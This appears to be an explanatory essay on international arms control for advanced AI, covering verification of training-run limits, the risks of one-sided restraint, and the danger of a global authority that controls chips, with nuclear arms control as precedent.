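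Critics of arms control argue that agreements bind only the side that keeps them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the United States is so eager to protect the negotiating process that it rarely acts on violations, and that it observes the spirit of an agreement long after its opponents have stopped. The Krasnoyarsk radar dispute partly supports this complaint, since the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty throughout. But the United States did publicly object to the violation, and the Soviet Union eventually backed down.

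Trump has opposed slowing AI at home while agreeing to talk with China. He said on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

In a dilemma, the critics' objection applies to restraint by one side, but not to restraint by both if each can verify that the other is complying. Much of the disagreement is therefore about verification. Someone who believes China could hide a large training run for years has good reason to reject a limit that someone with more confidence in monitoring would accept.

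Dafoe also writes that if one side eases off alone, the other may become more ambitious or aggressive. In most models of coercion, he adds, the overall risk still falls, but by less than if the other side did not react. These general models of crises may not apply if a short lead in AI gives a permanent advantage.

How much a country would lose by falling behind is also uncertain. Goldstein and Salib argue that if nuclear deterrence survives, the winner of the race will not "rule the world". If the United States fell behind, it might lose much of its ability to project force abroad, but it could still deter an invasion of its own territory. If leaders believed this, they would see less to gain from winning and less danger in restraint. They would have less reason to believe it if AI threatened their nuclear forces.

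Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) finds that uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can enable arms control between adversaries, according to the New Books Network's summary. One administration's refusal to agree is therefore poor evidence of what two governments will accept a few years later.

### The danger of a powerful enforcer

A world authority could in principle impose the rules that states cannot agree on. In 1946 the United States proposed an international body with direct control over dangerous atomic materials and activities. The Soviet Union answered with its own plan within days, and by the end of the year the talks had failed. Zaidi and Dafoe found that radical proposals like the American one can win serious official support, but the support may be weak or cynical.

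Success would have brought different risks. Dafoe warns that any political remedy for anarchy could concentrate too much power, and at worst lead to global totalitarianism. An authority that controlled the world's advanced chips could decide which countries and companies built AI. If one government took control of it, the others might have no way to resist. Baker and colleagues also call for safeguards against abuse and concentrated power, since equipment that detects forbidden training runs might also let someone spy on permitted ones.

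One way to limit the danger is to separate monitoring from punishment. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that would inspect both sides and reveal only whether each had complied. The International Atomic Energy Agency already checks states' nuclear activities and can report violations, but it has no army. A similar body for AI would leave penalties to governments. One country would find it harder to use such a body to dominate others, but a powerful state could also ignore it more easily.
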